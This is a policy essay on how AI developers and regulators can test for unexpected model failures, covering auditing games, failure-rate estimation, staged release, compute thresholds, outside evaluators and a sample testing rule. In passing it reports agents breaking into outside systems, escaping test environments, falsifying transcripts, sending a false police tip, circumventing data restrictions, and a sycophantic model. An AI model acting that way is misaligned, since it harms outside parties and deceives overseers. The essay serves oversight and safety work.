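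Three of the four teams found the aim. The team that failed could only talk to the model, while the others could also examine its internal workings and its training data. This suggests that access matters a great deal, but four teams are a tiny sample. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 19% to 99%. The teams also knew that they were playing a game with something to find, whereas testers of an ordinary model don't know whether there is anything to find and have to decide when to give up.

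A planner could use the same design to evaluate testers. If a developer plants ten different faults in copies of a model and its experts find six, the developer has some evidence about how much they overlook. The planted faults should come from people outside the testing team and be as unlike the faults on the existing list as possible, though they will still be faults that somebody thought of.

### Auditing by other models

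AI models can do some of this probing themselves, at a larger scale than any team of experts could. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Trenton Bricken, Rowan Wang and colleagues had an AI agent investigate the same model with the hidden aim. A single investigation found the aim 13% of the time, and the rate rose to 42% when another agent combined the findings of many investigations. A different agent, built to try many conversations quickly, found seven of ten other planted behaviours.

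Repetition helps less than one might hope. If ten investigations each had a separate 13% chance of success, at least one would be right 75% of the time:

1 − 0.87¹⁰ = 75%

But someone would still have to pick the right answer out of ten reports, most of them wrong. The cost of automated auditing therefore includes the hours people spend checking its findings.

Anthropic's search for break-ins tested automated review on real failures. The company used AI agents to find the 141,006 runs to save time, but Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the agents missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access. Staff found these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. This led to the much wider search, in which Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts.

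The first search failed because the transcripts selected for the model to review did not include the relevant ones, so a better reviewer would not have helped. Anyone who requires automated auditing should ask how the developer chose the records to audit, and have someone other than the developer draw a separate sample from all the records the company holds.

### Releasing in stages

A developer can also use early access as a test by giving a model to a few people, watching what happens, and then widening access. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, and the updated model flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. According to the company's account, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), before the release it had run its standard tests, asked experts to try the model, and compared the update with the old version on a small number of users.

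The standard tests of OpenAI's update looked good, and the users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some of the experts said that the model felt slightly off, but they couldn't name the problem. OpenAI had no test for flattery, so it gave more weight to the test and trial results and went ahead. It finished the release on April 25 and began to withdraw it on April 28. The trial missed the problem because it measured whether people liked the answers, and people like flattery.

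The right length for a stage depends on how often the failure occurs and how likely the monitoring is to recognise it:

average wait = 1 / (failure rate × share recognised × uses per day)

Suppose a new kind of failure occurs once in 100,000 uses, the monitoring detects a tenth of the cases, and the first stage produces 100,000 uses a day. The first detection would take ten days on average. A developer that wants a 95% chance of detecting the failure would need about 30 days, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three. Improving the monitoring to detect half of the cases would cut the 30 days to about six, and the improvement may cost less than the delay it avoids.

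The wait can be much longer when nobody is looking for that kind of failure. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide while working on example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic did not discover this until September 28, 72 days later. The police had marked the tip as spam, so it did little harm.

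The tip was one of several surprises that Anthropic considers much less severe than the break-ins. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four groups, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites and working around restrictions on data.

None of the 2026 incidents described here came from a customer using a released model, and OpenAI's research model was never intended for customers. Staged release therefore has to start inside the company, with limits on what a new model can access and how many copies may run during its first tests.

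### Deciding when to stop

Open-ended testing has no natural end, because the testers can always try something else. But the record of what they have found so far contains a clue to how much they are still missing. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on a similar problem while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and Good published the method in 1953. Applied to testing, the Good–Turing estimate is:

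chance that the next run shows a new kind of failure ≈ kinds seen exactly once / number of runs

To see why, take any one run and pretend that it came last. It would have shown the testers something new only if the failure in it appears in no other run. The kinds seen exactly once are precisely those cases. If testers have found six such kinds in 2,000 runs, then six of the 2,000 runs would have brought a surprise had they come last, so the estimate for the next run is 6/2,000, or 0.3%. (This assumes that a run shows at most one kind of failure.)

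Among a million similar runs, about 3,000 would therefore show a failure that is missing from the list. Some of these runs would share the same kind of failure, and one common kind might account for most of them. The estimate is rough when the counts are small. With only six kinds, the true chance could plausibly be from about 0.1% to 0.7%.

A planner can use the estimate to work out what the next discovery is likely to cost. Suppose each run costs $50:

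| Runs so far | Kinds seen exactly once | Chance that the next run shows a new kind | Expected cost of the next new kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 2% | $2,500 |
| 2,000 | 6 | 0.3% | $17,000 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 0.04% | $125,000 |

At some point the developer would learn more by spending the money on better monitoring or a different kind of test. But stopping the current tests at that point doesn't mean the model is safe. At ten million uses a day, a 0.04% rate of unlisted failures is still 4,000 failures a day.

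The estimate also gives the same weight to a rude reply and an attack on a hospital, so testers should count the serious kinds of failure separately. There may be so few of these that none has appeared exactly once, in which case the formula gives an implausible estimate of zero. The testers can then freeze the list of known kinds and keep testing. If another 3,000 runs show no serious failure outside the list, the rule of three puts the rate of such failures below 1 in 1,000.

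Software testers already use this approach. In *STADS: Software Testing as Species Discovery* (2018), Marcel Böhme treated new program behaviours as an ecologist treats new species, and used such estimates to judge whether further automated testing was worthwhile. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024), Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala used the Good–Turing estimate to link the rate at which a language model invents certain kinds of facts to the share of facts of that kind that appear only once in its training data. Neither paper shows how well the estimate predicts new kinds of dangerous behaviour in AI agents.

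Anthropic's first search shows one difficulty. If each of the three break-ins counts as its own kind, one kind appeared in four runs and two appeared once:

2 / 141,006 = about 1 in 70,000

If all three count as one kind of failure, "a model attacks real systems because the test is online by mistake", that kind appeared six times and the estimate is zero. If every run counts as a different kind because the details differed, the estimate is 6/141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. The testers therefore have to define a kind before they count, and the best definition groups two failures together if the same change would prevent both.

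Companies also need to record failures in a common form. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has asked them to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones. With shared logs, companies might find that a kind of failure one of them has seen only once has also occurred at others.

### When the estimate misleads

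The Good–Turing estimate works only if future runs resemble past ones, and a developer can break that condition by running more agents at once. If OpenAI had tested single agents 2,000 times, each with no trace of the others, it would have learned nothing about what 1,200 agents do together. The estimate could still have been low. For failures that arise between agents, the whole July episode is more like one run than 1,200. A developer that plans to run a thousand agents together needs many tests of a thousand agents, which are far more expensive than many tests of one agent.

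The conditions also differed from ordinary use in the other direction. Some of OpenAI's agents could reason for much longer than its customers' agents can, and those that reasoned longer were more likely to join the messages. When OpenAI later gave the models the instructions and software that surround its products, their tendency to break into systems outside the task fell more than a hundredfold. Counting failures in one setting would therefore be a poor way to estimate how many occur in the other.

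A model's failures can also change during training. OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found that the model had probed systems outside its task increasingly often as training went on. Some of these attempts earned a reward, which encouraged more. Serious cases of unauthorised communication also rose sharply, although the overall rate stayed about the same. A list of failures from an early version would have shown which kinds existed but understated how bad they would become. Each new version therefore needs its own count, at least of the serious kinds.

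Finally, testers can count only the failures they detect. Wijk and colleagues examined transcripts and found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of them, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the records that its graders and monitors ultimately saw. But a failure that leaves no trace adds nothing to the estimate, however common it is. The two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed the break-ins.

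A record with no failures can also mean that nobody looked for them. Ziosi and colleagues warn that the areas with few listed problems in their own survey of risk management may simply be less explored. Testers could report the number of runs alongside the number of failures for each type of task, so that readers can see whether a type with no failures was tested.

### Defence in depth

When testing cannot settle whether a system is safe, a developer can still limit the damage from any one unexpected failure. One way is defence in depth, which means using several layers of protection, each of which should still work if the others fail. A nuclear reactor has metal cladding around its fuel, a thick steel vessel around the core, and a containment building around that. It also has emergency cooling, and the authorities have plans to evacuate people nearby. The containment building helps even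 when the accident has a cause that the designers never thought of.

Layered protection works only if the layers don't share a weakness. In March 2011, a single tsunami flooded most of the backup generators and much of the electrical equipment at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. OpenAI's test environment had a similar weakness on a smaller scale, because the service that let agents talk to one another also gave them a route to the internet.

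American nuclear experts have argued for decades about how many layers of protection are enough. *On the Role of Defense in Depth in Risk-Informed Regulation* (1999), by four advisers to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes two schools. "Structuralists" go through the design asking what would happen if each layer failed, and add another wherever the consequences would be unacceptable. "Rationalists" estimate the probability of an accident, add layers to make up for what the estimate might have missed, and stop when the remaining risk is acceptable. The structuralist method works better for unlisted failures, since nobody has to say why a layer failed. But it has no obvious stopping point, because one can always ask what happens if the newest layer fails too.

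The two views came into conflict after Fukushima. In 2012, the Commission's staff wanted to require filters on the emergency vents of about 30 American reactors, so that operators could release pressure in an accident without releasing as much radioactive material. The staff calculated that the benefits they could measure did not cover the estimated cost of roughly $15 million a reactor. They recommended the filters anyway, partly for the sake of defence in depth. The commissioners ordered better vents in 2013, but in 2015 they decided not to require the filters.

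A simple calculation can help with the stopping point. Suppose each layer fails 10% of the time for reasons of its own, and there is also a 1% chance of something that defeats all of them together. With *n* layers:

chance that everything fails = 1% + 99% × (0.1)ⁿ

| Layers | Chance that everything fails |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.9% |
| 2 | 2.0% |
| 3 | 1.1% |
| 4 | 1.01% |

The second layer is clearly worth having, and the third still removes almost half of the remaining risk, but the fourth does almost nothing. After the third layer, the money should go toward reducing the shared cause of failure, for example by giving the monitoring its own network and staff. Nobody knows these percentages for unlisted failures, but a developer can still look for shared causes by switching off one layer at a time in a drill and seeing what else stops working.

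OpenAI's plan after the break-in follows the structuralist approach. The company assumes that agents may take over any single machine or service, and puts two separate sets of network controls around high-risk work. It also extends its monitoring of models' written reasoning to more of its training and testing. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but the company already knew about the incident when it improved its methods, so the claim is weak evidence that they would catch the next unexpected failure.

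The change to what happens after an alert may be more useful. In June, staff saw something odd but decided that it did not require them to stop the run. Under the new rules, they are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. This is a good rule for failures that nobody has listed, because staff don't have to understand what they are seeing before they pause.

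A planner can also estimate its cost. If each pause costs $20,000 and one alert in 200 is real, the company spends $4 million on pauses for every real failure it stops. That seems cheap for stopping another incident like the one at Hugging Face but expensive for stopping a false tip in a spam folder, so the developer has to decide which alerts count as severe.

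## Writing testing requirements: triggers, time, resources and testers

OpenAI can drop its 30-minute rule at any time because it set the rule itself. For a requirement to bind a developer, someone else must be able to tell whether the developer has met it. Whoever drafts such a requirement has to choose a trigger (the condition that makes the requirement apply), the amount of testing, the testers, and what happens after a bad result.

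### Triggers in current law

Most laws on frontier AI use training compute as a trigger. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties, including evaluation, incident reporting and protection against theft, for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ and applies most of its duties only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. New York's RAISE Act, whose final version follows California's closely, takes effect in January 2027.

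| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Training compute | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue test | None | Over $500 million for most duties | Over $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |

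A developer can estimate its training compute before it starts:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens in the training data

Training a model with 200 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is just over the European threshold and about an eighth of the American one.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker criticised such thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing, since small new models often beat much larger old ones and developers can improve a model a lot after its main training. In AISI's cyber tests, models did better with a higher token limit and no extra training, which supports her argument. Thresholds also go out of date. If better methods halve the compute needed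 for a given ability every year, then after three years a model trained with 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations can do what once took 10²⁶, but it falls below the threshold in American law.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler had already offered a good answer in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They recommend using compute as a first filter to pick out models worth a closer look, then using other evidence to decide what safeguards each one needs. Hooker's objection is strong against a rule that treats every model below the threshold as safe, but much weaker against a filter that regulators can override. Under the AI Act, for example, the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it is capable enough.

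A revenue threshold for required testing exempts small companies and universities, but it also exempts a laboratory that has billions of dollars from investors and no product to sell yet.

### When a capability trigger is hard to read

A trigger based on what a model can do is closer to the danger, but it needs a measurement people can agree on. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how hard that can be. METR was trying to find out how much faster Anthropic's models were improving than before October 2025. Its central answer was about twice as fast, but Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports how much the figure depends on the method:

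| Method | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own benchmark index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index with other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

Suppose a law required extra safeguards once the speed of progress had doubled. The developer would be exempt under the central estimate of 1.9 times but covered under the top of the interval. Coverage could also depend on whether the law counted only the acceleration from AI. METR guesses that about 80% of the acceleration comes from AI, so if progress were twice as fast as before, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast. A trigger worded as "the speed of progress has doubled" would then apply, while "AI has doubled the speed of progress" would not.

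A drafter can avoid much of this argument by specifying the index, the models it must include and which end of the interval counts. For a severe danger, the upper end is better because it makes developers with poor measurements take precautions early and gives them a reason to measure better.

### Elapsed time and incidents

A model can become more dangerous after its release, as people find better ways to use it. Developers can sign the European code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those who sign agree to update the risk report on their most capable models at least every six months. The code also calls for lighter tests during development, at points that the developer sets by time, training compute or changes in who can use the model.

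Incidents are a poor trigger for the first tests, because somebody has to get hurt before testing starts, but they are a good reason to test again. A duty to look for incidents would save more time than a shorter reporting deadline. Anthropic took 72 days to discover that one of its models had sent a false tip to the police. If a reportable incident took as long to find, the authorities would hear about it after 75 days under New York's deadline and 87 under California's.

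### Time, staff and computing power in the European code

The code's chapter on safety is one of the few official texts that covers how much testing to do. It requires developers to give their evaluators:

- enough time, with at least 20 business days as its example of what suits most risks and methods;
- access to the model, including its internal workings where appropriate and a version with as few safeguards as possible;
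- information about the model, such as its instructions and earlier test results;
- "adequate" computing power, staff and engineering support.

Evaluators should also know the field, for example through several years of relevant work.

Only the first item has a number, and twenty days can buy very different amounts of testing. Suppose a developer wants the 30,000 clean runs that would put a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, and each run takes an agent five hours. Twenty business days is 28 calendar days, or 672 hours:

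30,000 × 5 / 672 = 223

The developer would need about 220 agents running day and night. With enough computing power for only ten, it could give the testers their 20 days but finish only about 1,300 runs. If each task takes an agent a week, each agent can finish only four in that time. A requirement therefore needs to specify computing power as well as time, and the amount of computing power has to rise as agents take on longer tasks.

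The code lists four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. To find other risks, developers must search broader categories, such as public health and fundamental rights, and run open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour. The code is right to require this search, but it doesn't specify how much of it developers must do, so a developer could spend 19 days on the four listed risks and one afternoon on everything else.

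### Thresholds in company frameworks

Both the European code and SB 53 leave many details to frameworks that developers write themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria taken mostly from older dangerous industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

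They wanted each company to state its risk tolerance, meaning the highest probability and severity of harm it would accept, and then turn this into pairs of thresholds, one for the danger and one for the defence. In an invented example, once a model can complete half of a set of hacking tasks, the company's filters must block 99.9% of hacking requests. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining a tolerance, and many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable definitions. Most scored near zero on looking for risks that nobody had identified.

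These scores rate written frameworks, and a company may be more or less careful in practice. Siméon Campos, one of the reviewers, also led the work behind the criteria, so another group might have scored the frameworks differently. The review also predates Anthropic's February 2026 policy rewrite. But its most useful comparison doesn't depend much on the choice of standard. A company that matched the best of the twelve frameworks on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Companies can't reasonably call those commitments impossible, because a competitor has already made each one.

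SB 53 may be making testing commitments vaguer, because it allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer breaks its own framework. A company that promises "20 days of testing" can be fined for doing only 15, while one that promises "appropriate testing" is fairly safe. The blogger thezvi notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a separate framework for SB 53 alongside its main policy. Lawmakers can remove the incentive to be vague by setting the minimum amount of testing themselves.

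### The developer as its own tester

Developers know their models best and can test them earliest, so any workable system will rely on them for most of the testing. But they lose money when a test goes badly. American aviation regulators let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

Anthropic had an outside group, METR, review its February risk report. In its May review, METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. A staff survey had too few respondents and badly framed questions, and the argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before it could replace researchers. Outsiders can find such errors by reading a report, but they need the underlying data to find out what it omits.

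### What access produced at Anthropic

METR got much closer for its November assessment. Bot Mutiny reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on it for eleven weeks, or about 27 person-weeks. They held about 15 interviews and saw internal data on compute, staff numbers and test results. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free computing.

METR's access let it include models that Anthropic had not released, three of which had finished training since July, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This helps explain why METR's estimate was 1.9 when Anthropic had published 1.7 with one of its released models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. A law that covers only released models would miss the ones that speed up research most.

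METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and added that it was plausible the company had passed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures. The public sentence was defensible, since Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it left readers much more certain than the company was.

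In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, and also thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further after reading her colleagues' report and thought Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

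### What the redactions withheld

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table showing which evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR said the public therefore has to trust its judgement more than is ideal. The evidence could also be interpreted in several ways, so another team with the same data might have reached a different conclusion.

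Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that explaining what drives the speedup would give other developers "a roadmap" and increase the risk METR was worried about. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes his statement in full. This is a good reason to keep the evidence from competitors, but a government office or a second evaluator bound to secrecy could still read the full version and state publicly whether it supports the conclusions.

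Under a separate arrangement announced in October, Anthropic has given six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access close to an employee's. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the company gave up its right to block their publications. It can still ask them to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data, legal advice and details of a model's architecture. METR can describe what it removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified. These terms are much better than those of the November assessment, though "architecture" could still cover much of what makes research faster.

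Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs counters that big banks get whole teams of examiners and have decades of established procedure. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with documents. Still, six people provide about 300 person-weeks a year, eleven times what the November assessment took. They could investigate a handful of questions thoroughly but could not check everything a frontier developer does, so the evaluators, rather than the company, should choose the questions.

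### Licensed auditors and government testers

Embedded evaluators work at a developer by invitation, which the developer can withdraw, whereas a licensed auditor has a legal right to be there. But an auditor chosen and paid by the developer has a reason to keep the developer happy, as Arthur Andersen did with Enron before both collapsed. A regulator can reduce this problem by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a fee on all developers.

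Government testers such as AISI don't depend on clients for income, and they can see secret intelligence about attackers. But they may struggle to match the industry's pay, and ministers who want to attract AI companies can put pressure on them.

The European code requires outside evaluators, with two exceptions. A developer can do without them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it can't find anyone qualified after an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. Developers could come to use the second exception routinely while there are so few evaluators. A levy that paid to train more evaluators would make that exception harder to use.

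| Tester | Main advantage | Main weakness | Best used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows the model and can start during training | Loses money from a bad result | Most named failures |
| Embedded outsiders | See internal data and unreleased models | Few people, present by invitation | Checking claims and searching for unlisted failures |
| Licensed auditor | Has a legal right of access | May depend on the client for fees | Confirming that the required testing took place |
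| Government body | No client, and can use secret intelligence | Pay, staffing and political pressure | Weapons-related tests and reading redacted evidence |

### What happens after a bad result

Anthropic's first scaling policies promised to pause development if its safeguards fell short. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the revised version had dropped this promise, and that the company would no longer pause when it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. One good argument for the change is that a careful developer that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead. But Stelling and colleagues had warned two months earlier that measuring risk against competitors could let standards fall across the industry. If every company waits for a lead before pausing, companies will be least likely to pause when competition is closest.

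The White House accord that six companies signed in September encourages outside evaluation, but it is voluntary. OpenAI proposed a much stricter rule the same month, under which a developer would need a safety case before training could continue. If the evidence were unclear, training would stop until the developer could make its case, whereas the revised scaling policy may let it continue. Someone other than the developer would still need to judge that case.

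In his essay of 30 November, Amodei proposes a middle course, a law that would cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Mathur reports that companies would have to assess a model before training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would then examine it, and regulators could block its training, internal use or sale if they found the risk unacceptable. Amodei also opposes letting companies escape liability by complying with the law, and wants American states to be free to set stricter rules.

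This covers internal use, where most of the 2026 incidents began, and it gives someone outside the company the power to order a stop. It doesn't define an unacceptable risk, the same gap Stelling and colleagues found in the companies' own frameworks. Thezvi supports the testing requirement but points out that the major developers already test before release, so a mandate adds little until it states what must stop when a test fails.

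Fines can be too small to deter violations. The largest fine for one violation under SB 53 is $1 million, which a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue earns in about ten minutes. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue, or $1.5 billion for that company.

### Six weeks and fourteen days

Anthropic also announced that it is delaying the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will extend the delay if its security isn't good enough by then. It has paused the general release of new frontier models as well. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei considers six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

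From now on, the company will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build later ones. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* notes that Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days for the industry. Some rough arithmetic shows the difference. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every 45 days and each one makes research 10% faster than the last. During a 14-day wait its researchers use the previous model, so in each cycle they lose:

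14 × (1 − 1/1.1) = 1.3 days of progress

That slows research by about 3%. With a 90-day wait they would always be two models behind, which slows it by about 17%.

The 14 days are also half the 28 calendar days considered enough for most evaluations under the European code. Unless the testers start during training, the company could be using a model to build its successor before they have finished testing the model. A 60-day wait would leave time for the tests and for fixing some of the problems the testers find.

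Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. The blog accepts that some delay took place, because the company mentioned it in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The 14-day rule exempts safety and security research, and Anthropic decides which work qualifies. It could therefore relabel other work as exempt, the same problem that makes safety shares hard to audit. The embedded evaluators could help by recording the dates and checking a sample of the exempt work.

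### A sample requirement

The following rule is for an invented developer with $2 billion in yearly revenue that releases three frontier models a year.

1. **Trigger.** The developer tests every model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. It also tests any smaller model that beats one of these on agreed measures of hacking, biology or autonomous work. Testing comes before the model goes on sale or runs as an agent on the company's ordinary systems. The developer repeats it every six months and after any serious incident.
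2. **Amount.** Each round lasts at least 20 business days and uses at least $3 million of computing power. Of this, $1.5 million pays for 30,000 runs aimed at named failures, $1 million for open-ended testing, and $500,000 for a few attempts with as much effort as a well-funded attacker could afford.
3. **Testers.** Eight people work on testing all year. The regulator chooses four of them from outside organisations and pays them from a levy on developers. They have an employee's access and can publish their findings, and the regulator sees whatever the company removes.
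4. **Consequence.** If the testers see a severe failure or can't finish, the model stays in a restricted environment until the developer has fixed the problem and repeated the round. The outside testers decide what is severe, using definitions that the regulator approved beforehand.
5. **Records.** The developer reports every round, including abandoned ones. It tells the regulator within 72 hours of learning that an agent has left its assigned environment.

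| Clause | Reason | Yearly cost | Likely evasion, and a defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Compute is known early, and the capability test catches small, able models | $6 million for two repeat rounds | Stopping just below the line or training through a partner. Count partners' compute. |
| Amount | Time is of little use without computing power | $9 million for computing and $23 million in profit lost to delay | Filling the 30,000 runs with easy tasks. Let the outsiders choose half of them. |
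| Testers | The company loses money from bad results | $4 million | Burying the outsiders in documents. Let them draw their own samples from the full logs. |
| Consequence | Unclear evidence should not count as a pass | $11 million if one model a year repeats the round | Blaming a faulty test. The round still counts unless the outsiders agree. |
| Records | Repeated attempts can produce a lucky pass | $1 million | Not looking for escapes. Stage some and check that staff report them. |

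The total is about $54 million a year, or 2.7% of revenue. These figures assume that each run costs $50, each tester costs $500,000 a year, and a new model earns $100 million a year in profit. They leave out the cost of slower research while staff wait for the new model. More than half of the total is profit lost by releasing models later, so the cheapest improvement would be to start testing before training ends.

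One repeated round a year is a realistic allowance, since even a good model will sometimes fail one of the 30,000 runs by chance.

If a round of testing finds a severe failure of a kind not on the list, or if one that the last round missed appears in use, the next round should get ten more business days and twice the money for open-ended testing.

The testing requirement can fall after three rounds in a row without such a surprise, but only if the testers also find at least eight of ten faults that outsiders have planted in copies of the model. The next round can then be five days shorter, to a minimum of ten days, with a quarter less for open-ended testing. The planted faults are there because three rounds without a surprise could just mean that the testers are bad at finding problems. A team that finds half of such faults on average has about a 5% chance of finding eight or more out of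 ten. A team that finds 80% on average will pass about two times in three, so the developer may have to wait a little longer for a reduction it deserves.

If the amount rises twice in a row, the developer should limit what the model can reach and how many copies may run at once until a round of testing produces no surprises. Longer testing is probably the wrong response.
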